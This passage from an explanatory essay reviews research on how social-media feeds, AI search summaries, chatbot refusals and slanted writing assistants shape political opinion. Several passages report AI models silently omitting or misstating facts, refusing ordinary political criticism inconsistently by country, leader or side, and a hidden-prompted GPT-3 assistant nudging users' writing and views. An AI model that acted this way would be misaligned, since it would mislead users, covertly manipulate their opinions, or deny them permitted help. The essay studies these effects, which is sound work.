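| With liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |

By far the largest change was a drop in posts from news organisations, from about 27 in every 100 on the chronological feed to 11 on the algorithmic one. The share from liberal outlets fell by more than half, from 8.5% to 3.7%, as did the share from conservative outlets, from 3.2% to 1.3%. The share from activists on both sides rose.

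The conservative tilt was much smaller, about 2.5 more posts in every 100. Even the algorithmic feed had nearly twice as much liberal content as conservative, probably because many of the participants were Democrats (46%, against 21% Republicans). The algorithm also favoured popular posts. The median post had 40 likes on the chronological feed and 933 on the algorithmic one.

All these things changed together, so we can't tell from the experiment which of them affected opinions. It could have been the extra conservative posts, the missing news, the more popular posts, or the extra time on X.

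The results by party weaken the explanation that opinions shifted because the algorithm showed people more conservative posts. Among Democrats, the conservative share of political posts rose from 5.4% on the chronological feed to 9.3% on the algorithmic one. Among Republicans and Independents, it rose only from 52.4% to 54.2%. Yet Republicans and Independents accounted for most of the change in opinion, and Democrats' views barely moved. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that conservative posts may mostly persuade people who are already sympathetic to them, but caution that the sample is too small to compare the parties reliably.

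### New accounts that stay in the feed

Turning the algorithm off does not reverse the change in opinions caused by turning it on. Gauthier and colleagues propose that this is because the algorithm introduces people to new accounts, which they then follow and continue to see after returning to the chronological feed.

To test this, the researchers collected the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Turning the algorithm on raised the conservative share of those accounts by 0.17 standard deviations and the share of conservative activists by 0.18. It had no significant effect on how many liberal accounts or news outlets people followed. Turning the algorithm off did not significantly change any of these measures.

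The researchers then looked at the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithmic one for seven weeks. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in these feeds than in those of people who had never switched, a relative increase of 60%. A chronological feed contains only posts from accounts a person follows, so the difference must have come from the new accounts people had started following. Before the experiment, the groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way.

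If this explanation is right, long-term users of the algorithmic feed should already have the views that newcomers acquired in seven weeks. The averages fit this quite well. The score for Republican priorities was 43.3% among long-term users who stayed on the algorithmic feed, 42.5% among newcomers to it and 37.8% among people who stayed on the chronological feed. The figures for lacking a positive view of Zelensky were 41.0%, 40.9% and 33.4%. This evidence is only suggestive, because long-term users had chosen their feed and the two groups may have differed all along.

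This could also explain why removing the algorithm had no effect on attitudes at Facebook and Instagram. If the algorithm had already shifted users' attitudes by 2020, three months without it would change little. Nobody has run the matching experiment on Facebook, giving the algorithm to people who have never used it, and such people would now be hard to find. The results might also differ because the platforms do, since people go to X for politics.

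The evidence for this mechanism has two weak points. The lists of followed accounts cover only 556 people who started on the chronological feed, about half of them in each group, so the difference between the 8.0% and 11.7% who followed a conservative account is about ten people. Also, no group in the experiment turned the algorithm on and then off again. The claim that newcomers would keep following the new accounts and keep their new opinions is based on people who had used the algorithm before the experiment and who kept theirs for seven weeks without it.

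### Doubts about the X experiment

People who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older than typical users, more of them had been to college (63% against 56%), and more used X for serious news (73% against 68%). These differences don't bias the estimated effect of turning the algorithm on, because everyone in that comparison had started on the chronological feed, but other people might have reacted differently.

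Turning the algorithm on and turning it off may also have had such different effects because the two groups of users differed to begin with. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to match in age, education and other recorded traits, and the difference in effects remained. But they didn't measure traits such as how much people like to control what they read. Someone who goes to the trouble of changing a default might react more strongly to a new feed than someone who never thinks about it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't exclude this.

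Most participants' use of their assigned feed could only be measured by self-report. About 85% said they had used it always or most of the time. The researchers could check the feeds of participants who ran the browser extension, and 89% of them were on the right one. People who ignored their assignment make the two groups more alike, so they are more likely to have hidden an effect than created one. Dropouts could be a bigger problem, because 22.7% of people who had to change feeds left the study, compared with 20.9% of the others, but the main results held up when the researchers allowed for this. Another limitation is that participants knew which feed they were on and that the study was about feeds.

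The effects are small, and several of the confidence intervals in the table come close to zero. An effect of 5 points could matter a great deal on a platform with tens of millions of American users, but the experiment included only people who used X at least several times a month. Less frequent users see less of the feed and would probably change less.

The results also describe X as it was in the summer of 2023. Celia Díaz Catalán, a researcher at the Complutense University of Madrid, points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm changes constantly and the results could be different today. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months when the experiment began, and he publicly endorsed Trump about a year later. But according to Gauthier and colleagues, a study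 from long before Musk bought the company found that the algorithm Twitter introduced in 2016 favoured right-wing content.

Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that in this setting the most engaging political content happened to be conservative. In another country the same algorithm might favour the left. The experiment provides no evidence on whether an owner's aims matter.

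### Moving hostile posts up or down

Gauthier and colleagues tested X's feed as the company had built it. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues instead slanted a feed themselves to measure the effect of one type of post. *Science* published a version in 2025.

The study's browser extension intercepted each participant's algorithmic feed on X and sent it to a server, where a language model identified the political posts and scored each one on eight features. These included hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before any intervention, such posts made up 10.6% of what participants saw.

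The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 participants, all Democrats or Republicans whose feeds contained at least some politics. Feeds stayed unchanged for the first three days. For the remaining week, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed for some participants, so they saw 91% fewer than a control group. Others got about 11 extra hostile posts a day, all in line with their own politics, which raised their exposure by 23% compared with a separate control group.

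Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those shown fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group (95% interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those shown more ended up 2.5 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). Either effect could be close to zero. But the two experiments used different people and ratings shifted in opposite directions, which would be an odd coincidence if hostile posts had no effect.

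Most participants (74%) said the extension hadn't affected their experience, and others guessed at changes that the researchers hadn't made. So participants probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Their unawareness also meets one condition for the third face of power, that people don't notice what is influencing them.

Piccardi and colleagues say the effects are about as large as three years' growth in hostility between American parties. The last survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows whether the effects lasted another week. The effects on emotions seem to have faded quickly. In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and less sadness (by almost 4), but when asked afterwards about the whole week, they were no different from the control group.

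Gauthier and colleagues found no change in feelings towards the parties, even after seven weeks. This is compatible with Piccardi and colleagues' result, because they removed nearly all of one kind of post, chosen because it was likely to cause hostility, whereas switching from a chronological to an algorithmic feed changed the political mix by a few posts in a hundred.

### Six months on three platforms

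Stray and colleagues used the same technique for much longer, altering feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their normal feeds or get one of five alternatives. Two of these moved up posts that showed qualities such as compassion and reasoning, and one also moved insults and outrage down. A third replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes, and a fourth replaced them with posts likely to interest both parties. The fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

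Taken together, the five alternative feeds reduced affective polarization by 0.027 s.d. On a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed would be less polarized than about 51% of the control group. The gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one shrank by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale, partly because they felt cooler towards their own. Individually, only the feed that added news (0.044 s.d.) and the feed that moved constructive posts up and insults down (0.042 s.d.) had statistically significant effects.

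The effect is small and the plan included ten main outcomes, so the result could plausibly be due to chance. Still, all five feeds moved polarization in the same direction, and so did the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues. The feeds had no significant effect on support for political violence or empathy with the other side. They also had no significant effect on knowledge of the news, even among people who got extra news.

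Only 3,739 people answered the last survey, but the researchers found no sign that those who left differed from those who stayed. They think the effects would be larger if a platform adopted one of these feeds for everyone, because their extension worked only on desktop computers and couldn't change what other people chose to post. They also call the effects sustainable, but they measured them while the altered feeds were still running, so it is unknown what would happen after a return to the normal feeds.

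People with the altered feeds spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit but about 20 seconds more a day on X, so a platform's existing algorithm doesn't necessarily keep people there longest. Participants reported somewhat worse experiences overall, mainly those who got extra news or posts that defied stereotypes.

### Bluesky and YouTube

Bluesky, a smaller network similar to X, lets outside researchers build their own feeds. William Brady and colleagues tested three such feeds on 2,000 Democrats and Republicans in the eight weeks around the 2024 election, and published the results in *Nature* in May 2026. One feed was chronological, and one ranked posts by predicted engagement, as large platforms do. The third reduced the influence of extreme users by moving down toxic posts and anything from people who post constantly.

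According to Northwestern University's *Researchers found that ‘diversifying’ social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026), the engagement feed increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. People on the engagement feed came to think their network was more hostile to the other party, and they underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts. Their posting, liking and sharing did not differ significantly.

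These are beliefs about other people, and neither the Meta nor the X experiment found that such beliefs changed. They could affect what people raise in public. If the café owner thinks her neighbours approve of abuse, she may decide not to mention her rent. The Bluesky results show no sign of people keeping quiet for this reason over two months, since they posted about as much as before. Bluesky's users also lean left, so the results may not apply to other networks.

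Experimental evidence suggests that YouTube's video recommendations have small effects on polarization. Liu and colleagues reported this in a 2025 paper, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. A filter bubble is a set of recommendations that keeps giving people more of what they already agree with. Stray and colleagues class the study as a laboratory experiment on a simulated platform, and say such experiments may not reflect what happens on real platforms. Short exposure would also miss the mechanism that Gauthier and colleagues propose for X, because people need time to find new accounts, follow them and read their posts.

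## AI-written answers in search, and what they leave out

On an ordinary results page, the café owner can see the titles even of articles she doesn't open. Google now often puts an AI summary, called an AI Overview, above the results. If she asks whether closing a street hurts shops, a language model writes a short answer with links to a few sources, and she may not look at the results below it.

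A system that writes AI answers in search retrieves pages that seem to match the query, selects passages, condenses them into a few sentences and cites some of the pages. Information can drop out at each step. Suppose a local traders' association writes on its website that rising rents hurt shops more than street closures do. The system may not retrieve that page, or it may retrieve it but take every passage from longer pages. If the association also writes that sales fell for a year and then recovered, the model may shorten this to "sales fell". The system may also cite the page without using anything in it, which makes the answer appear to draw on more sources than it does.

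### Fewer clicks below a summary

Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) analyses the browsing records of 900 American adults who let an app track them in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and 18% of these produced an AI summary.

| What people did next | Pages with a summary | Pages without one |
|---|---|---|
| Clicked an ordinary result | 8% | 15% |
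| Clicked a source cited in the summary | 1% | Not applicable |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The summaries did not necessarily cause the whole difference between 15% and 8%. Google shows summaries far more often for questions than for other searches. A summary appeared for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "why", and for 53% of searches of ten words or more, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Even without a summary, someone who asks how long to boil an egg might be less likely to click a link than someone who types the name of a shop. Pew also reran the searches in mid-April instead of recording the pages people saw, and some summaries may have changed or disappeared by then.

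Pew's figures can't prove that Google's AI summaries take clicks away from websites, because Pew didn't randomly assign which searches showed a summary. Thubron, in *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*, nevertheless treats the figures as disproving Google's long-standing claim that the summaries don't have this effect. A browser extension like Powermeter could settle the question by hiding the summary on a random half of searches.

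The 1% figure doesn't depend on that comparison. Pew matched clicks only against the first three links in each summary, so the true figure may be slightly higher, but hardly anyone opened a cited source. People who relied on a summary therefore mostly relied on its text alone, which had a median length of 67 words.

### One-sided summaries and opinions

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a one-sided summary changes opinions. In April 2025 they showed 2,004 Americans a mock results page about raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page listed four results that stressed benefits, four that stressed harms and four that were neutral, in random order.

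A control group saw only these results. Everyone else also saw a summary of about 100 words, at the top or in the middle of the page, that stressed either the benefits or the harms. GPT-4o, instructed to emphasise one side, had written the summaries from the headlines and snippets on the page, so they contained no facts that the control group couldn't read. Afterwards, people rated the issue itself, how likely they were to act on it (by drinking raw milk, for example) and a policy such as restricting raw milk sales.

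| Shift towards the summary's stance, compared with no summary | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | d = 0.25 | d = 0.27 |
| Intention to act | d = 0.09 (not significant) | d = 0.21 |
| Policy support | d = 0.04 (not significant) | d = 0.23 |

The effects on attitudes are nearly as large as the shifts of about 0.3 standard deviations that Epstein and Li got by reordering whole pages of search results.

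Xu and colleagues report that the summaries shifted all three outcomes, but that finding comes from their main test, which combined the two kinds of summary. When the two kinds were tested separately, only summaries of harms clearly changed people's intentions or policy support. The difference between the two kinds could be due to chance, so this doesn't establish that warnings persuade better than praise. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, though clearly only for summaries of harms (d = 0.17). It made no significant difference to intentions or policy support.

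The control page had no summary, so the experiment measures the effect of adding one more slanted text. It can't show whether it mattered that a machine wrote the text or that the page labelled it an AI Overview. A human editor's paragraph with the same slant might have worked just as well. Testing this would have required another group that saw the same words under a different label. People who trusted AI more tended to shift further, which suggests that the label played some part, but the researchers didn't assign trust at random and asked about it only after people had seen the page.

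People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so extra reading time didn't cause the effect. Since the pages with summaries had more text, people may have spent less time on the balanced results underneath. They couldn't click on the results, and the median participant finished the whole study in under five minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether the effects would persist after further reading or last until the next day.

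### Debated questions on Google itself

Xu and colleagues built the slant into their summaries, whereas Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, examined what Google's own products produce. In December 2025 they ran 11,500 queries through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews and the Gemini 2.5 Flash model with web search turned on. They also ran separate sets of queries about politicians and trending topics.

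On debate questions, such as whether the military should use robots or whether governments should restrict meat to reduce global warming, 33.4% of the AI Overviews opened with a yes or a no. Only 5.6% of Gemini's answers did, so Google can evidently build a system that takes sides less often. The count covers only how an answer begins. Some of these summaries may have gone on to present the other side, so they are not necessarily as slanted as those in the experiment by Xu and colleagues.

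AI Overviews appeared for 93.8% of queries asking what a particular American politician is known for. A rating service classed 11.4% of their sources as having questionable credibility, compared with 10.6% for ordinary search and 15.0% for Gemini, but it had ratings for only about half of the sources. The difference between AI Overviews and ordinary search is slight, though Grossman and colleagues worry that the sources for AI-written answers are less credible.

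AI Overviews were less common for news, appearing for just 8.1% of trending queries and 4.8% of those that had started trending within the past five days. Google may be holding summaries back while facts are still uncertain. One summary named Jake Paul as the winner of a boxing match that hadn't yet taken place, apparently because of a satirical Facebook post. Since summaries are rare on breaking news, they probably have little direct influence on which new stories people notice first.

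### Which pages the system retrieves

Grossman and colleagues compared the sources with a measure called Jaccard similarity:

J = pages on both lists ÷ pages on either list

Ordinary Google results and AI Overviews had an average J of 0.18, the same as two lists of ten pages with three pages in common (3 shared pages ÷ 17 different pages). The average was 0.16 for ordinary results and Gemini, and 0.11 for AI Overviews and Gemini, although a Gemini model also writes the AI Overviews. Chance variation explains little of this low overlap, because two AI Overviews for the same query had an average J of 0.66.

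A low overlap doesn't show that the summaries miss anything important, since many pages can support the same answer. Bing's ordinary results have even less in common with Google's. On a similar measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, they scored 0.14, compared with 0.23 for Google's AI Overviews. But someone who uses Bing still gets a list of titles to choose from.

Some publishers exclude themselves from Gemini's answers by blocking Google-Extended, the crawler setting that controls whether Gemini may train on a site or cite it. Gemini never cited 21 popular publishers that Google Search and AI Overviews both used regularly, including the *New York Times*, the BBC and Reuters, and all 21 block Google-Extended. AI Overviews were also less likely than ordinary search to cite sites that block it, even though Google says the setting doesn't affect AI Overviews. Grossman and colleagues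 couldn't explain this difference.

In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran 11,000 real search queries through ordinary Google Search, AI Overviews, and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with and without web search. They also tested Perplexity's search engine with the model Grok 4.1 Fast to check their main results.

The 100 websites that AI Overviews cited most had a 68% overlap with the 100 that ordinary Google cited most, while GPT-4o-mini's top 100 had overlaps of only 24% and 25% with those lists. The 68% is compatible with the much lower figure from Grossman and colleagues because Google's two systems often use the same websites overall but tend to pick different pages for any one query. GPT-4o-mini took 27.3% of its citations from encyclopedias and other reference sites, compared with about 10% for Google's systems. It took only 0.1% from social media.

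It is unclear whether AI summaries favour official sources. Pew found that government websites made up 6% of the links in summaries and 2% of those in ordinary results. Grossman and colleagues found that, for the same query, AI Overviews were less likely than ordinary search to cite government sites. The findings may differ because Pew compared links in summaries with links in ordinary results overall, and the searches that produce summaries may be the ones for which official pages are useful. Google may also have changed the system between April and December 2025.

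### What survives the selection and rewriting

Reddit is a site of discussion forums where users vote comments up or down. Its AI search feature, Reddit Answers, writes answers from those discussions. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026) compares these answers with the full threads behind them. The researchers submitted 10,000 questions from real posts in 20 advice forums to Reddit Answers, three times each.

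The researchers wrote each question by condensing a forum post, so every question had at least one relevant post. The system retrieved that post for 36% of questions from large forums and 43% of questions from small ones. Other posts may have been just as useful. The researchers found that few of the retrieved posts matched the question as closely as the original did, but this is hardly surprising given how they wrote the questions.

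The system's answers depended almost entirely on what it retrieved. For questions from large forums, two runs that found the same posts gave nearly identical answers 90% of the time, while runs that found different posts did so in only one of 8,657 comparisons. A better language model wouldn't restore a view that the retrieval step never supplied.

Reddit Answers also favoured comments that were already popular. The median comment it used had scored higher than 91% of the comments in its thread, compared with 45% for the median comment it didn't use. Only 0.53% of the comments it used had a score of zero or less, compared with 5.1% of all comments. A downvoted comment may be wrong or abusive, and leaving it out then improves the answer, but it may also be a sensible opinion that most people in the forum dislike. The voting data don't distinguish between the two.

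Rewriting then removed most signs that a person was speaking. Words such as "I" and "my" made up 3.3% of the quoted comments but 0.06% of the answers. If a shopkeeper writes "I lost a third of my customers when they closed our street", the answer might say that closures can reduce trade, and a reader can't tell that the claim comes from one shop.

General-purpose models rarely used such accounts. Goyal and colleagues gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini 1,000 of the questions and let the models decide whether to search. GPT-5 searched when answering 20.0% of the questions, and GPT-4o-mini when answering 3.6%. When they required the models to search, only seven of GPT-5's 2,065 citations and none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 were to Reddit.

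Huang and colleagues measured how much each cited source contributed to an answer. They split the answer into single statements and used a language model to judge how well each source supported them. If an encyclopedia supports 60% of the statements about street closures, a council report 50% and a forum thread 10%, the average is 40% and the thread is 30 percentage points below it. In AI Overviews, social media and forums were on average 22.1 points below the other sources cited with them, and sources with a negative tone were 13.8 points below. Wikipedia was 5.4 points above.

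Pages of under 200 words also scored far below average, but largely because of the scoring method. The researchers divided each page into passages and counted only the one that best supported each statement, which gives longer pages more chances to score well. When they averaged over all passages instead, nearly all of the difference disappeared. The figure for forums may be partly an artefact of the method too, if many forum pages were short. The scores also don't measure whether a neglected source had anything useful to add.

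Answers written after a web search contained fewer hedging words, such as "maybe" and "perhaps". GPT-4o-mini used about 25 per 1,000 words without search and 15 with it (40% fewer), while AI Overviews used 10 (60% fewer). Huang and colleagues conclude that search removes cautious language while preserving confident language. But words such as "always" and "never" also fell, from about 10 per 1,000 to 7 for GPT-4o-mini with search and 5 for AI Overviews, so the balance moved only moderately towards confidence. The researchers also suggest that the answers sound more certain than the sources justify, but they compared the answers with those of a model working from memory, not with the sources. Some of the drop in hedging may be justified, since a model has less reason to hedge after looking something up.

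### Refusals by models made in China

Reddit Answers declined only about 1% of the questions, almost always the same ones. Some models decline requests on political topics far more often. The developer may have a safety rule, such as one against writing election disinformation, or a law may require the developer to block a topic. Sometimes neither explains why a model answers one request and declines another that is almost identical.

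Chinese rules from 2023 explicitly prohibit AI-generated content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability, according to Pan and Xu's *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026). Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator before launch. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS).

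Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, 100 times each. In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of them, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models, including Llama 2, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, refused between 0% and 2.8%. (CEIAS gives the range for Chinese models as 30% to 60%, which overlooks ChatGLM.)

Models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this gap was much smaller than the one between Chinese and American models, so training on Chinese text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The gap between Chinese and American models also shrank on 30 less sensitive topics, which suggests that the Chinese models weren't simply less capable or more cautious about everything. ChatGLM, which refused least often of the Chinese models, was the only one of them released before the 2023 rules took effect. But it also came out of academic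 research, which might explain its lower refusal rate instead. Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

A refusal at least shows the user that something is missing, but some answers in the study left out or misstated key facts without any sign of it. One Chinese model's answer about internet censorship said that the government manages the internet in accordance with the law, and left out the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign websites. Another answer described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers missed the key facts completely, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. The rate for two other Chinese models, BaiChuan and ChatGLM, was about 8%, within the American range.

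Comparing models from different countries can't isolate the cause of a difference in their answers, because the models differ in too many ways. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) therefore compared each of ten models' responses to requests that differed only in where the political activity took place. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse when the activity was in China than when it was in a foreign or fictional country, a difference that general caution about politics wouldn't explain.

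Liu and colleagues also varied whether a request involved organising people and whether it supported or opposed the government. Organising mattered more, and the Chinese-developed models were more likely to refuse help with mobilising people even when the event was peaceful and pro-government. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly left much criticism online but removed posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective and also refused some critical requests that involved no organising. In Chinese, they were more likely to deflect than to refuse outright.

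Refusing to help people organise can make a grievance harder to raise, so it comes closer to producing a nondecision than leaving a source out of a summary does. Still, people can write a leaflet without a chatbot, and the experiment didn't test whether any real grievance went unheard. Models that anyone can download also handled requests about China differently from requests about other places, so people outside China may encounter the same refusals when they run a copy.

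### Refusals by American models

American models also treat political leaders differently. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a test of ten commercial models by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions. The models came from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Testers in Australia asked them for political criticism of governments and leaders in ten countries. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, and 14% of requests about the five freer ones.

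Refusals varied widely by model and by leader. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests. Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick each refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and all five about Thailand's king, but wrote all five about Donald Trump. With only five requests per leader, a result of three out of five is weak evidence, but a difference between five refusals and none is hard to attribute to chance.

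Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning referred to criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch in nearly all of its refusals about the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Those laws don't apply to someone writing a flyer in Australia, though a company that does business in Thailand might still worry about them. A model's stated reasoning isn't always the cause of its answer, so the test doesn't show whether the developers intended these refusals or they emerged from training.

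Osmonbekov also reports a study in *Nature* whose researchers found Chinese state media in a widely used collection of training text. They asked American models the same political questions in Chinese and English. The Chinese answer was more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude Sonnet, 84% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude Opus, where 50% would mean no difference. When the researchers trained Llama 2 further on 6,400 examples of state-scripted news, it gave a more favourable answer than the original model nearly 80% of the time. A government thus doesn't need the developer's cooperation to influence what a foreign model leaves out or plays down, and the effect may be larger for people who ask in that government's language.

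*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* reports that Llama 2, Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro refused a significant number of requests to write election disinformation. All three were much more likely to refuse when asked to write as a right-wing person than as a left-wing one. A safety rule against disinformation explains why the models refuse, but not this difference, since the rule should apply equally to both.

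*Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* found an even clearer inconsistency when it tested how GPT-4 answered attitude questions in the role of a political figure. The model refused 23% of requests to answer as Rosa Luxemburg, the Marxist revolutionary, and 98% of requests to answer as Jörg Haider, the Austrian far-right politician. Its stated reason, that it couldn't respond as a real person, applies to both. The models in these two papers are several generations old, so the exact rates may no longer hold. Researchers can check newer models for similar inconsistencies by changing one detail of a request, as Liu and colleagues did, and seeing whether the stated reason explains the change in refusals.

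### Whether people then rank issues differently

The audits record what systems retrieve, write and refuse. Huang and colleagues say they did not measure whether users notice the differences or respond to them. To establish an agenda-setting effect, researchers would have to show, for example, that people who read summaries about street closures with no mention of rents later ranked rents lower in importance than people whose summaries mentioned them did.

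The available experiments did not measure how important people considered an issue compared with others. Xu and colleagues asked people what they thought of raw milk or fluoride. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which AI summaries of social-media discussions changed what people believed the majority thought and how balanced they considered the discussion. Like the Bluesky experiment, that research measured beliefs about other people.

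In *From SERPs to Sound*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) gave 483 people both a page of search results with an AI overview and an AI-generated podcast on the same topic. Opinions changed more when people heard the podcast first, and more on moderately controversial topics, such as whether obesity is a disease, than on highly controversial ones, such as abortion. Every results page included an overview, so the study can't isolate the overview's effect. The study again measured agreement with a statement.

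Gauthier and colleagues asked people on X to rank policy areas after seven weeks with an assigned feed. Researchers could ask search users the same question after hiding AI summaries from a random half of them for several weeks, but none of these studies included it.

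## Writing assistants that suggest one side of an argument

A writing assistant is a language model that suggests the next words as the café owner types. Gmail, Google Docs and Microsoft Word all have one. Unlike an AI summary, which she only reads, a writing assistant's suggestions can become part of what she writes under her own name.

Suppose a woman is writing to her council about a proposal to close the high street. She types "Closing the high street would" and pauses. After a second or two, her writing assistant suggests an ending in grey text, "drive away customers who come by car". She can press a key to accept the words, change them, ask for others or keep typing. "Give people room to sit outside" would have fitted the sentence just as well. If the assistant suggests some kind of loss every time she pauses, her letter may come out more hostile to the closure than she had planned,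 and she may become more hostile to it herself.

### Why a suggested sentence might change the writer's mind

She may learn a new argument from the suggestion, as she would from an article. For example, she may never have thought about customers who come by car.

The writer may also persuade herself by writing. Psychologists knew long before language models that getting people to argue for a position can move their own opinion towards it, though they disagree about why. One theory, cognitive dissonance, is that people dislike having written something they don't believe and adjust the belief. Another, self-perception, is that people work out what they think partly from what they have said. A third, biased scanning, is that the arguments people have just written are the ones that come to mind when somebody asks for their opinion.

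A fluent suggestion might also make a view seem normal, or like what informed people think, so that she goes along with it. Or she may accept the words because that is quicker than writing her own, which would change her letter without changing her opinion.

| Explanation | Effect of reading the same arguments in a list | Effect on people who accept no suggestions | Effect of a warning about the slant |
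|---|---|---|---|
| New arguments | As strong as the assistant's | Opinions shift | Weaker shift, if people discount one-sided arguments |
| Self-persuasion by writing | Weaker than the assistant's | Opinions shift only if they write the ideas in their own words | Little change once they have written the words |
| The view seems normal | Depends on whose opinion the list seems to be | Opinions shift | Weaker shift |
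| Saving effort | No shift in opinion | No shift in opinion | No shift in opinion to prevent |

### An assistant for or against social media

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans recruited through Prolific to write at least five sentences in reply to a mock Reddit post about whether social media is good for society. They randomly assigned 507 participants to write unaided, 508 to write with an assistant that argued for social media and 491 to write with one that argued against it.

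The suggestions came from GPT-3, a language model by OpenAI. Each time the software sent a participant's text to the model, it added a hidden request at the start to explain why social media is good (or bad) for society. When participants argued firmly for the other side, the model continued their argument despite this request, so the researchers inserted a second hidden request just before the participant's latest sentence. Judges later rated 86% of the complete sentences the model suggested as supporting the intended side, compared with 62% of the suggestions that only finished a sentence the participant had begun.

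A separate group of 500 judges labelled the sentences in the posts. Unaided writers argued that social media is bad in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times more likely to argue that social media is good (95% interval 1.83 to 2.30), and those with the critical one were 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). These figures come from a logistic regression, so they are probably ratios of odds, not percentages. If so, about 44% of sentences were favourable with the favourable assistant, compared with 28% unaided, and about 55% were critical with the critical assistant, compared with 38% unaided. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation.

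People wrote 63% of their sentences without help, wrote another 25% jointly with the model, and accepted 11.5% whole. About one in four accepted none of its suggestions, while one in ten let it write more than three quarters of the post. The shift was larger among people who wrote quickly, at 0.38 for those who finished in under 160 seconds compared with 0.20 for those who took four to six minutes. People chose their own pace, though, so we can't tell from this gap how much of the effect came from saving effort.

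Participants then took an opinion survey, which delayed the main question so that it didn't come straight after the writing. Of the unaided writers, 35% said that social media is good for society, compared with 45% of those who had the favourable assistant (d = 0.22). The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Saving effort can't explain a change in survey answers. However, opinions moved less than half as far as the posts did, measured in standard deviations.

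The two groups with assistants differed only in the direction of the slant, and they ended up roughly 0.4 standard deviations apart. This comparison isolates the effect of the slant better than a comparison with the unaided writers, who had neither a slant nor an assistant.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end to ask people what they had thought before taking part, because stating a view beforehand can commit someone to it. Even these answers leaned towards the assistant's side, by 0.14 standard deviations. Some people seem to have remembered their earlier opinion as closer to the one they had just written.

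### Who noticed

Among people whose opinion the assistant supported, 10% disagreed that its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Among people whose opinion it contradicted, 30% disagreed, but more than half still called the suggestions balanced and reasonable. About a third of those it supported and a fifth of those it contradicted thought that the assistant had inspired or changed their argument.

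I would not read these answers as proof that the influence went unnoticed, partly because the survey's words "balanced" and "reasonable" mean different things. A person who saw that every suggestion praised social media might still find the praise reasonable.

Many of those who denied any influence may also have been right, because a 10-point difference in the survey could come from only one person in ten changing an answer.

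Few participants seem to have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. When asked what the study was for, only about 14% mentioned the assistant's effect on people's opinions.

### What a writer does with a suggestion

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people for *Reactive Writers* who had just written about social media with a slanted assistant, and showed each of them a replay of their session. They also analysed 1,291 of the sessions that Jakesch and colleagues had recorded.

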